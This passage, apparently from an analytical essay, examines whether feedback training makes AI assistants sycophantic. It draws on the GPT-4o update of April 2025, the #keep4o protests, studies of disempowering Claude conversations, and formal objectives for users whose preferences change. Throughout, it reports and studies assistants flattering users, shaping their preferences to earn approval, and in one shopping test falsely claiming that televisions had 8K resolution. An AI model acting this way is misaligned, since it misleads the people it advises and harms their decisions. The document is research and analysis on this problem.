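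Tired raters could be mistaken for raters who have come to like praise. If a rater who chooses praise 40% of the time starts choosing at random in half of her comparisons, she will choose praise 45% of the time. But if she starts at 60%, the same tiredness will lower her rate to 55%. An audit should therefore include some pairs in which raters already favour praise. Random choices would lower praise's share on those pairs, while a growing taste for praise would raise it.

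### An audit of what changes the raters

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* is the most detailed plan for finding out why labels shift. Its hypothesis concerns stress rather than agreeable assistants. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that validate feelings immediately and unconditionally. They report no direct evidence of this and rely mainly on accounts of strain among content moderators and safety labelers, whose working arrangements are often similar to those of raters.

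One of their five predictions is about the raters: that this preference grows as they are exposed to more distressing material. The other four are about the models trained on the raters' labels.

- The validating style should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on distressing prompts.
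- Affected models should spend more of an answer on validation and less on steering the user towards help.
- When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, affected models should be more likely to offer support and less likely to give a standard refusal.

The predictions about models would be tested with 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Each model would answer every prompt at least five times, and software would measure features such as how early validation appears. A proposed pilot would test these measurements by comparing three training stages of Tülu 3. It could not show whether stressed raters caused a result, especially since GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the model's newly generated comparisons.

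Only developers and their contractors have the data needed to test the prediction about raters. An audit would need the labels, which are often timestamped, and each rater's identity, earlier tasks, hours, breaks and workload. If those records are missing, auditors can estimate session lengths from the timestamps and exposure from the share of distressing prompts in a rater's recent work. They would also check whether any shifts in preferences coincided with changes in instructions, models or contractors' policies.

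Developers usually test a reward model by checking how well it predicts labels that they kept out of its training. Those labels typically come from the same raters, so the test would not reveal a drift in the raters' preferences. If the raters have all come to choose praise 60% of the time, a reward model that predicts 60% passes the test.

The same plan could test for the effects of an agreeable assistant, with the changes shown in the table.

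| Part of the audit | Stress | Exposure to an agreeable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to record | Distressing material judged | Time spent with each assistant, at work and at home, and how agreeable each version was |
| Test pairs | Unconditional validation or a more measured reply | Praise or correction, for both bad and sound plans |
| Where a shift should appear | Prompts about distress | Prompts in which users are wrong about their own ideas |
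| Comparison group | Raters who handle little distressing material | Similar raters who use a franker assistant or none |
| Other causes to rule out | Changes in tasks, instructions and models | The same, plus stress and tiredness |

The pairs about sound plans help separate changes in raters' taste from changes in their judgment. If raters choose praise more often only when the plan is bad, they may have become worse at spotting mistakes. If they also choose praise more often when the plan is sound, they have probably come to like it more.

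Auditors would then compare the change among exposed raters (E) with the change among unexposed raters (U), where 0 means before the exposure and 1 means after:

$$\hat\delta = (p_{E,1} - p_{E,0}) - (p_{U,1} - p_{U,0})$$

If the exposed group's preference for praise rises from 40% to 60% and the unexposed group's rises from 40% to 45%, the estimated effect of exposure is the difference between the two rises, or 15 percentage points. Taking the difference removes the effect of new instructions or any other change that influences both groups equally. The estimate may still be biased, because people who are growing fonder of praise may choose to use an agreeable assistant more. A developer could prevent this by randomly assigning paid raters the assistant they use at work, though their use at home would be harder to control.

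In step 4, the shift in a training round's data equals the estimated shift multiplied by the exposed raters' weighted share of that round's labels, as in the earlier calculation for stressed raters.

### Giving recent labels more weight

Some methods assume that newer preferences are better. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) proposes a version of direct preference optimisation for datasets collected over a long period, during which people's preferences may have changed. It uses a Bradley-Terry model in which rewards can vary over time, and gives recent labels more influence. In its simplest form, exponential weighting of this kind minimises

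$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i} \ln P_i$$

where *t*ᵢ is the time of label *i*, *T* is the present and *P*ᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to the rater's choice. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value makes old labels count for less.

This makes sense when preferences change for good reasons. If people learn that a medicine is unsafe, their old approval of answers that recommended it should count for little. But the weighting depends only on the date, so it treats a preference that the assistant induced the same way.

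Suppose a developer collects ten equal monthly batches of labels, and raters' preference for praise rises by two points a month, from 40% to 58%. If all labels have equal weight, praise wins 49% of the time. Giving recent labels more weight, with γ = 0.7 per month, raises that average to about 54%. If the assistant starts with an even split and λ is 0.1, training reduces praise to about 40% with equal weights but raises it to about 83% with recency weights.

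Recency weighting removes much of the protection that comes from pooling old labels with new ones. If exposure to assistants changed the raters' preferences, recency weighting gives the most influence to the people whom the latest assistant has had the longest to affect, which shifts the next assistant further. Dates are also a poor guide to exposure, since someone who labeled data last week may have used assistants far less than someone who did so last year. A developer with exposure records could instead give less weight to heavily exposed raters, whatever the date of their labels.

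## What ratings and complaints about deployed assistants show

Companies that run AI assistants hear from people who have used them for months or years, much longer than any experiment so far. But a company usually changes its assistant for everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group. A change in ratings or complaints therefore nearly always has several possible causes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

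On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April because the model had become too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI trains its models on many reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

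This can happen without any change in what users want. Suppose the primary signal scores the correction of the café owner's plan 0.3 higher than the praise, while the thumbs signal scores the praise 0.5 higher. If the thumbs signal has weight *w* and the primary signal has the rest, the praise leads by

$$0.5w - 0.3(1-w) = 0.8w - 0.3$$

With a KL penalty of λ = 0.1 and an even starting split, training on the primary signal alone produces an assistant that praises the plan about 5% of the time. Giving the thumbs signal a weight of 30% raises this to 35%, and a weight of 50% raises it to 73%.

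It is uncertain how much the thumbs reward contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not report a test that removed this reward and kept the other changes. It also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its standard tests on fixed sets of prompts gave good results, but none tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results. Those users seemed to like the update, so OpenAI released it. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side choices and usage, so it relied partly on the same kind of signal as the new reward. If users give flattering answers too many thumbs-ups, both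 the training and the test will favour a flattering model.

After two days of monitoring early usage and feedback, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night. On the Monday it started restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help if people tire of flattery, but it would not if they had come to depend on it. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues also suggests that return visits can keep rising while enjoyment falls.

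The episode is good evidence that training amplifies a preference for agreement (step 2 of the loop), although the thumbs reward was only one of several changes. It provides little evidence about step 3, because people who had always liked agreement would have clicked the same way as people whose tastes had been changed by earlier versions of ChatGPT.

The complaints count slightly against a strong version of the loop. GPT-4o had been available for almost a year, yet many of its users noticed the extra flattery within days and objected. The A/B test may not have shown this dislike because the people who complained were not typical users, or because people liked each flattering answer but disliked the pattern after seeing enough of it. OpenAI has not published the data that would distinguish between these explanations.

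### Protests over the loss of GPT-4o

OpenAI trained its next default model, GPT-5, to be less sycophantic by scoring its answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use and making that score part of the training reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were less common than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

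On 7 August 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Many people who were used to an agreeable assistant protested the change to a less agreeable one under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users objected to the retirement partly because they found the newer model cold. Protests like these would be expected if months of agreement make people less tolerant of disagreement, but they could also have had other causes.

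In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a friend or companion. About 13% described practical dependence, such as relying on the model to run a creative business, and 6% expressed both. Many users also said that GPT-5 was less creative or less reliable. Lai concludes that the forced loss of choice turned individual grievances into a collective protest about users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief or anger.

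Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and collected 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts. A language model sorted the posts by topic, demands and reasons, with up to two reasons per post. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. These shares are provisional. Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, on 200 posts. One human researcher's agreement with the majority of five models ranged from moderate to good.

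Wu's categories don't record whether people missed being agreed with. Someone who says GPT-4o understood her may miss its warmth, its memory of earlier conversations or its habit of taking her side. The café owner might join the protest because GPT-5 pointed out the missing wages, or because it did so coldly.

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested whether newer models really had less empathy. They sent the same scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 emotional scenarios, such as grief, panic attacks and a teenager's self-harm. They ran each scenario five times on each model, and an automated judge scored all 2,100 answers from 1 to 10.

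| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5-mini recognised crises better than GPT-4o but was more willing to give advice that, under the scoring rules, should come from a professional. Keeman and Keeman suggest that users remembered GPT-4o's occasional unusual insights, which a more consistent model rarely produces. They did not test this, and o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more than GPT-4o's.

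The result does not show that users imagined the change. The standing instructions told every model to be warm, which may have hidden a difference in how warm the models are by default. The scores were also near the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference to appear. GPT-5-mini is a smaller model than the one most protesters complained about. The judge was a product of the first author's company, and there were no human ratings to check it against. Above all, empathy is different from agreement, which OpenAI's measurements suggest fell sharply. Users may have noticed that real change and described it as a loss of empathy.

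At least five explanations fit the protests, and several may apply to the same person. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing people answers from both models without saying which model wrote each one.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Expected result with unlabelled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Users had grown used to agreement | GPT-5 was much less sycophantic | Long-time GPT-4o users choose agreeable answers more often than similar newcomers do, whichever model wrote them |
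| Attachment to GPT-4o itself | Posts about friendship and grief | The preference weakens when people cannot recognise the model |
| Lost working routines | Posts about work built around the model | GPT-4o wins mainly on the tasks and prompts that users had adapted to it |
| Dislike of a forced change | Posts about choice and rights | Neither model has a clear advantage |
| GPT-5 was worse in some ways | Complaints about creativity and reliability | Newcomers also prefer GPT-4o on those tasks |

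Only the first explanation involves the preference shift that step 3 requires, and it has the least direct evidence. In their posts, users describe attachment, lost routines and anger about choice, but a growing taste for agreement has to be inferred from the timing. The timing is ambiguous, because people who had always liked agreement would also have protested when they got less of it.

The number of protesters is a poor guide to how common any of these feelings were. OpenAI (2026) reported in January that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though posting under the hashtag peaked around the model's retirement the following month. If long exposure had made most people unable to tolerate a franker assistant, more of them should have returned to GPT-4o. The figure probably understates how many people liked the model, since free users could not select it and many people never change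 a default. By then OpenAI had also made the newer models warmer, so users had less reason to switch back.

OpenAI said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which got new personality settings. This is the closest thing to a documented case of step 4, since the opinions of people who had spent months with an agreeable assistant influenced its successors. But OpenAI did not say that it had used these users' ratings in training, and there is no evidence that GPT-4o had created their preference.

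Later updates did not all make the assistants more agreeable either. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that GPT-5.2 Instant was made more conversational on 22 January 2026 and more measured and grounded in tone on 10 February. In March, an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats in response to user feedback. Developers appear to adjust tone in both directions as complaints come in, which could interrupt a feedback loop early.

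### How users rated risky conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with Claude that could leave people less in control of their own lives. They distinguished the risks of an assistant distorting a user's beliefs about the world, making moral judgments on the user's behalf, and taking over decisions that should express the user's own values. If Claude confirmed that the café owner didn't need to count her wages, the conversation would risk distorting her beliefs. If she asked Claude to write every message to her business partner and sent them without reading them, the conversation would risk distorting her actions.

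The team used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, so that no person had to read them. Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. When beliefs were at risk, it was usually because Claude had validated what the user already thought, and seldom because it had invented false information.

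To study how these risks changed over time, the team examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk more often than to conversations in general. The team found this pattern for all three kinds of risk and across topics, so it is not only because people rate personal chats more generously than failed coding sessions.

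Approval was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their own values or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs. This contrast is partly a result of the method. The classifier often identified the low-approval cases because the user expressed regret, for instance over a message that Claude had drafted, and people who regret taking advice are unlikely to press thumbs up. Users who still believe something false don't have that reason to rate the conversation poorly. Ratings therefore usually don't reflect harms that users haven't noticed.

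These figures support step 1 only loosely. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a franker reply at the same point. The risks also extend well beyond sycophancy. In one test conversation, a tired and hungry user asks the assistant to decide what to do next, and one reply orders the user to eat, take a break and then get back to work. Sharma and colleagues count this reply as disempowering because it makes the decision for the user, but it does not flatter the user or endorse a mistake.

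That conversation comes from an experiment on whether training would encourage disempowering replies. The team wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit them, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and picked the best answer using a preference model (their term for a reward model) trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking from a larger number of answers did not much change the share of disempowering replies.

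Training on users' thumbs ratings alone would therefore probably make risky conversations more common, whereas training on this preference model would leave them about as common as before. A reward model's other goals may thus limit some of the behavior that users' ratings would otherwise encourage, much as OpenAI's primary reward signal did before April 2025. But the prompts were artificial, and the AI grader sometimes classified near-identical answers differently.

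### Why the share of risky conversations rose

The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose during 2025, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10%. The suspected loop would produce such a rise, as would several ordinary changes, and Sharma and colleagues decline to name a cause.

People talked to Claude more about the riskiest topics, but this doesn't fully explain the increase in risky conversations, because their share also rose within those topics. The release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May roughly coincided with the increase. However, the increase unfolded over several months, and a new model alone should have produced a sudden jump.

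Another explanation is that users may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles, or that more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback. Better models might also have changed which conversations people rate. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky and 500 are complaints about plain mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, the risky share rises from 4% to 5.3% (40 of 750), even though the number of risky conversations is the same.

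One of the team's suggestions is that people who use Claude for longer may grow more comfortable confiding in it and asking it for advice. That would change what they talk to it about, but not necessarily which answers they prefer.

The team also compared each topic's monthly popularity with how risky its conversations were. The two rose and fell together for mental health (a correlation of 0.92) and moved in opposite directions for software (−0.92). These correlations don't establish that risky answers attract users to a topic, because with only about 14 months of data, any two quantities that both happened to grow during 2025 would be strongly correlated. Sharma and colleagues add that such a pattern could appear even if users disliked the risky answers.

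### Who stays to rate

Several of these explanations are forms of selection, in which the ratings change because different people are giving them. The change in an average rating can be split into two parts. Let *s*ᵢ be the share of ratings that come from group *i*, let *p*ᵢ be how often that group prefers praise, and let a prime mark the later values. Then

$$p' - p = \sum_i s'_i\,(p'_i - p_i) \;+\; \sum_i (s'_i - s_i)\,p_i$$

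The first sum is the part due to people changing their minds, including any induced preference shift, and the second is the part due to selection.

Suppose half the ratings come from people who choose praise 70% of the time and half from people who choose it 30% of the time. Praise then wins 50% of the time overall. If flattery annoys the second group and they rate half as often, they supply a third of the ratings, and praise wins 56.7% of the time. With λ = 0.1, an assistant that initially praised half the time would now praise about 94% of the time.

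People annoyed by flattery behave in ways that could change who rates assistants. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. It describes four common reactions, each of which would affect the ratings differently.

- **Changing the instructions.** Some users told ChatGPT to challenge them. They may then approve of frank answers, but they no longer see the flattering default and so cannot mark it down.
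- **Ignoring the praise.** One user had learned to skip straight to the useful part. A thumbs up for that part also rewards the flattery around it.
- **Switching to another assistant.** People who left for Grok or another rival took their dislike of flattery with them, so ChatGPT lost their ratings and the rival may have gained them.
- **Giving up personal conversations.** Some kept ChatGPT for practical tasks only. They remain active users and may still rate its code, but they no longer rate its personal advice.

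The last reaction would be especially easy for a developer to miss. The total number of users and the number of ratings per user could both look healthy even if people who prefer frank personal advice stopped having the conversations where flattery matters most.

Users who valued the validation, such as those dealing with trauma or isolation, had good reason to stay. By a rough count of emotional words, positive and negative discussion of sycophancy were about equally common, at just under 10% each. The study covers only people who wrote about the subject on one forum, so it cannot show how many users left or stopped rating. Users also judged the same product differently. One complained that GPT-5 agreed with everything, while others in the same months protested that it was cold.

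Selection can also shift ratings in favour of frankness. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less sycophantic model, some of the people who most wanted validation may have left. At least one #keep4o poster in Lai's collection talked of getting used to Gemini instead. The remaining users would then seem more tolerant of disagreement, and a developer might wrongly conclude from their ratings that people had adapted to the franker model.

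To separate selection from a change in preferences, researchers have to follow the same people over time, as Chen and colleagues did with voters on a public site. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation on its own, so they could not tell whether a user's preferences had changed. Even following individuals would not be enough if people who disliked flattery had stopped rating before the study began.

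Selection could also drive a feedback loop without step 3. A flattering assistant drives away people who prefer frankness, so the remaining ratings favour flattery more, and the next assistant drives away a few more people. In the example, this loop stops once everyone in the second group has left and praise wins 70% of the time. That share can rise further only if the people who stayed come to like praise more.

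## Which preferences to train towards when preferences change

In January, the café owner is grateful when her assistant points out the missing wages. By June, after months of praise from the assistant, the same kind of answer annoys her and she presses thumbs down. A developer with both ratings has to decide how much each should count in training the next assistant. Collecting more ratings would not settle this, because both of hers may accurately record what she wanted at the time.

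The June rating reflects what she wants now, and she is the one who will read the answers. The reason to use the January rating is that the assistant had not yet influenced it. But people also change for good reasons. Perhaps she has since hired an accountant, knows about the wages and doesn't need a third warning. A developer who always trains towards the January rating ignores what she has learned. Always using the June rating has a different problem, which is that it rewards the assistant for whatever made her change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that if alignment only means satisfying expressed preferences, it cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that wins their approval by shaping what they want.

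### One answer with two scores

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process, which consists of possible situations *s*, actions *a*, the chances of moving from one situation to another, and a single reward function. Their version adds the person's cognitive state θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and moods. An action can change both the situation and the person:

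$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each cognitive state has its own reward function *R*_θ, so the café owner can give the same answer one score in January and another in June. Before training begins, someone has to choose which state's scores to add up.

Suppose she brings the assistant three plans, each with a serious flaw, and the assistant must answer all three in the same style. If it praises the plans, her January preferences change to her June preferences after the first answer. The other styles don't change them. These scores are invented for illustration.

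| Style | January self, per answer | June self, per answer | Total as scored at the time | Total by her January self | Total by her final self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Praise | −1 | +6 | 11 | −3 | 18 |
| Blunt correction | +3 | −1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Tactful correction | +2 | +1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Praise has the highest total, −1 + 6 + 6 = 11, if each answer counts as she scored it at the time. Blunt correction has the highest total if her January scores are used instead. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives, which lead to three different styles in this example.

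| Objective | Whose scores count | Style chosen | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is when she gets each answer | Praise | Rewards changing her if later scores make up for the cost |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Praise | Ignores any earlier objection to the change |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Blunt correction | Holds her to old preferences |
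| Natural shifts | The person she would have become without the assistant | Blunt correction | Gives no credit for helping her improve on that |
| Constrained real-time | As in real-time reward, but the assistant must not alter how her preferences develop | Blunt correction | May allow little beyond inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person as she is now, one answer at a time | Blunt correction | Overlooks later effects |
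| Privileged reward | A version of her that the developer considers right | Depends on the version | Someone has to pick the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become, none of whom may do worse than with no assistant | Tactful correction | Any version can veto an answer |

The news app described earlier maximized real-time reward, and it gained clicks over a whole session by first irritating its reader. Carroll and colleagues study a fairly broad class of cases in which only one change is possible and it can't be reversed. They prove that, over a long enough horizon, a system always gets more real-time reward by influencing the person if it can score higher on average after the change.

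They compare RLHF to final reward because a rater judges an answer after reading it, when any flattery or persuasion has had its effect. RLHF also resembles myopic reward, since it usually scores one answer at a time. A myopic assistant corrects the café owner if it first meets her in January, but if it first meets her in June, it praises her every time because praise then scores 6. That praise would keep her resentful of criticism, although the assistant would not set out to make her that way.

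Initial reward looks safer, since the assistant cannot change its scores by changing her preferences. But this depends on when the developer measured those preferences. If the first measurement is in June, three rounds of praise score 18 and three blunt corrections score −3, so the assistant works to preserve a preference that an earlier assistant may have created. Retraining doesn't necessarily help, because she will express the same preference again. Even a good starting preference can become outdated. If she really had learned her accounting by June, an assistant that still served her January preferences would go on lecturing her about wages. Pooling old labels with new ones, or mixing in reference data, causes a milder form of the same problem, because it slows legitimate learning as well as drift.

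Optimizing initial reward can also change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, but a poet's life would make him hate poetry. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes. The natural-shifts objective fails here too, because he would have kept the ambition without the assistant. This objective resembles the earlier penalty on preference shifts in recommender systems.

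Under ParetoUD (short for Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability"), an assistant is acceptable only if every reachable version of the person would rate it at least as highly as having no assistant. The method then selects an acceptable assistant that no other acceptable one improves on. Tactful correction passes, with a total of 6 from her January self and 3 from her June self. But if her June self scored a tactful correction at −1, only an assistant that gave no opinion would pass. Reachable versions include those she would become only if the assistant flattered her, so the ratings of a self that never exists could rule out mentioning the wages.

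The first two objectives also assume that January and June scores are on the same scale, because they add them together. Preference labels cannot establish this. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, adding 10 to all of her June scores leaves each of her June choices as likely as before, but it raises the real-time total for praise from 11 to 31. Subtracting 10 instead lowers the total to −9. Initial reward and ParetoUD avoid this problem because they only compare scores given by the same self.

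Carroll and colleagues doubt that a cleverer formula would do better, and they give two examples with identical numbers to show why. In one, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He scores this at −100 beforehand and at +100 once he believes in conspiracies. In the other, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She scores the nudge at −100 while tired and at +100 once she has energy. In both cases, the original self scores doing nothing at 10 and the changed self scores it at −100. Over three rounds, the total real-time reward in each case is 100 for influencing the person and 30 for doing nothing. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but no formula that uses only these scores can recommend both. The cases differ in how the change comes about and whether the person has reason to welcome it.

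### Adapted, informed and idealised preferences

In the fable of the sour grapes, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Judged by his own preferences, he then loses nothing by going without them, but he has those preferences only because he can't have the grapes. Jon Elster (1982), in *Sour Grapes*, calls such wants adaptive preferences and asks why they should guide social choices when a lack of options has shaped them. An assistant that never criticises similarly removes one source of frank advice, and the café owner may come to value frankness less as a result.

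Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning by whether the change in preference reverses. A farm worker who moves to the city may come to prefer it. If moving back would restore his old preference, the change was probably habit. If he would still prefer the city, he has probably learned something, although addiction can be hard to reverse too. A developer could give the café owner a frank assistant for several weeks and then ask her again which kind she prefers. Elster also argues that a preference is not adaptive if the person knows she is free to choose otherwise. Her taste for praise would therefore deserve more weight if she could easily turn on a frank setting and left it off.

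Adapting to circumstances is often sensible, though. Someone who gives up hope of a concert career and comes to love teaching music has not obviously gone wrong. Elster can reply that people sometimes reshape their wants deliberately, which he regards as autonomous, whereas the fox's wants change without his knowing it. He admits that he has no general criterion for autonomous wants, only a list of ways they can fail to be autonomous. He is firmer in denying that contentment is enough. He argues that a large gain in autonomy can be worth some frustration, and that nobody should solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers. The same objection applies to praise that keeps the café owner content with a losing plan.

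In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi (1982) starts from preference autonomy, the principle that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for her. But he distinguishes her manifest preferences, which her behaviour shows, from her true preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. A similar but more practical idea is a reflective preference, which a person would still endorse after being informed and thinking it over.

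In *On Preferences and Promises*, Regan (1985) asks why a hypothetical preference should outrank an actual one. If satisfying preferences is what matters, it is unclear what good it does someone to satisfy a preference she doesn't have. Saying that she would be happier after reflection doesn't help, because reflection might leave her with wants that are harder to satisfy, and because the appeal to happiness abandons the theory that satisfying preferences is the basic good.

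Regan's objection concerns ultimate preferences, not preferences about means. His example of a preference about means is a man's wish to go to Chicago to see a friend who, unknown to him, has moved to Los Angeles. The café owner is in the same position if she prefers the praise because she believes her wages don't count. She wants a profitable second café, so correcting her helps her get what she already wants. Harsanyi's standard is therefore most convincing when the assistant has changed her beliefs. If she knows her wages count but doesn't want to hear about them, a developer who overrules her has to claim to know what she would want in a better state of mind.

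She may have a view about that herself. In his Tanner Lectures (2005), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes how people can reflect on what they feel, approve or disapprove of it, and want to stay as they are or change. His best-known example is an addict who craves a drug but does not want the craving to move him to act. The café owner might likewise be hurt by criticism and wish she could take it better. On Frankfurt's view, that wish reflects what she stands for more than the hurt does, which would be a reason to train towards the wish.

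It is not obvious why a desire about a desire has more authority, or why the regress should stop there. Frankfurt later answered that it stops when a person identifies wholeheartedly with one of her conflicting desires. But an assistant could shape that identification too, by praising her for trusting her instincts until she is proud of ignoring critics. A record of how she wanted to respond to criticism before she used the assistant would offer some protection, but relying on it would again favour her January self. The objectives above also leave little room for desires about desires. Carroll and colleagues note that their reward functions can express attitudes to a change of preferences only indirectly.

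Another approach, proposed by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew in his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, is for people to decide about their future using a weighted average of the values they hold at different times. In the café example, if the January scores have weight *w* and the June scores have weight 1 − *w*, praise scores 6 − 7*w* per answer, tactful correction 1 + *w* and blunt correction 4*w* − 1. Praise scores highest if January's weight is below 62.5%, blunt correction if it is above 66.7%, and tactful correction only in the narrow range between.

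With equal weights, praise wins because her June self feels more strongly. An assistant that can create enthusiastic later selves can therefore sway the result towards what those selves prefer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, add that such averaging ignores what makes someone a single person instead of a series of moments. A defender can reply that every choice with lasting effects weighs later selves somehow, so it is better to make the weights explicit. Developers could also give less weight to selves that the assistant produced, but they would need evidence on induced preference shifts that is still missing.

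The most ambitious proposal is extrapolated volition. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that AI should aim for what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be. He meant this for humanity as a whole, but Carroll and colleagues apply it to individuals as a form of privileged reward. However, nobody can consult the improved person. A developer can claim that a café owner, if she were wiser, would thank the assistant for its bluntness, or for its praise, and she cannot prove otherwise. Extrapolation is more defensible in small steps that she can check, such as showing her the accounts and asking again what she prefers. Several practical proposals do roughly this.

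### Rating advice after seeing the consequences

A rater who judges advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing raters the consequences before they judge the advice. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so they use simulated ones. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a person or a model standing in for one acts on the advice, another model simulates the outcome, and the rater then judges the advice.

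The model that predicts the outcome must not take the assistant's sales talk as input. The assistant then gains nothing by making a product sound better than it is, because its words can change the predicted outcome only by changing what the user does. The prediction may still be wrong, but the assistant has no incentive to introduce errors.

Liang and colleagues tested this with shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. In the shopping test, a customer wanted a product with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and had to ask the assistant which of three products had it. The true value of the outcome was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the purchase lacked the feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Paying $800 when $600 would have been enough therefore scored 0.75. For each task, a large language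 model simulated the raters and produced 10,000 training comparisons.

Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while the true value fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. After hindsight training, it said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

The team then had 200 people each shop with one of the two assistants. Participants rated their assistant once after deciding what to do and again after those who bought something had learned whether it met the requirement.

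| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the outcome | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer running an A/B test on immediate satisfaction would have seen almost no difference between the assistants. The benefits partly carried over to other tests, but sycophancy changed little. On one measure where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, and the hindsight model scored 0.667.

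Advice about a second café is harder to judge in hindsight than advice about a television. If the café fails after two years, the owner may blame the rent. If a correction persuades her not to open it, she never sees the loss she avoided and may resent the adviser. Real hindsight therefore tends to undervalue good warnings. The study had a similar gap, since people who bought nothing learned nothing more before their second rating. A simulation could fill the gap by showing her how the café would have done, but only if the simulating model counts her wages, because a model that has learned from users like her to ignore owners' wages would forecast a profit.

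The theory behind the method also assumes that the user's underlying preferences stay fixed. Hindsight can therefore correct a user's false belief about the plan, but it may do little about their dislike of criticism.

### Deliberation, values and written principles

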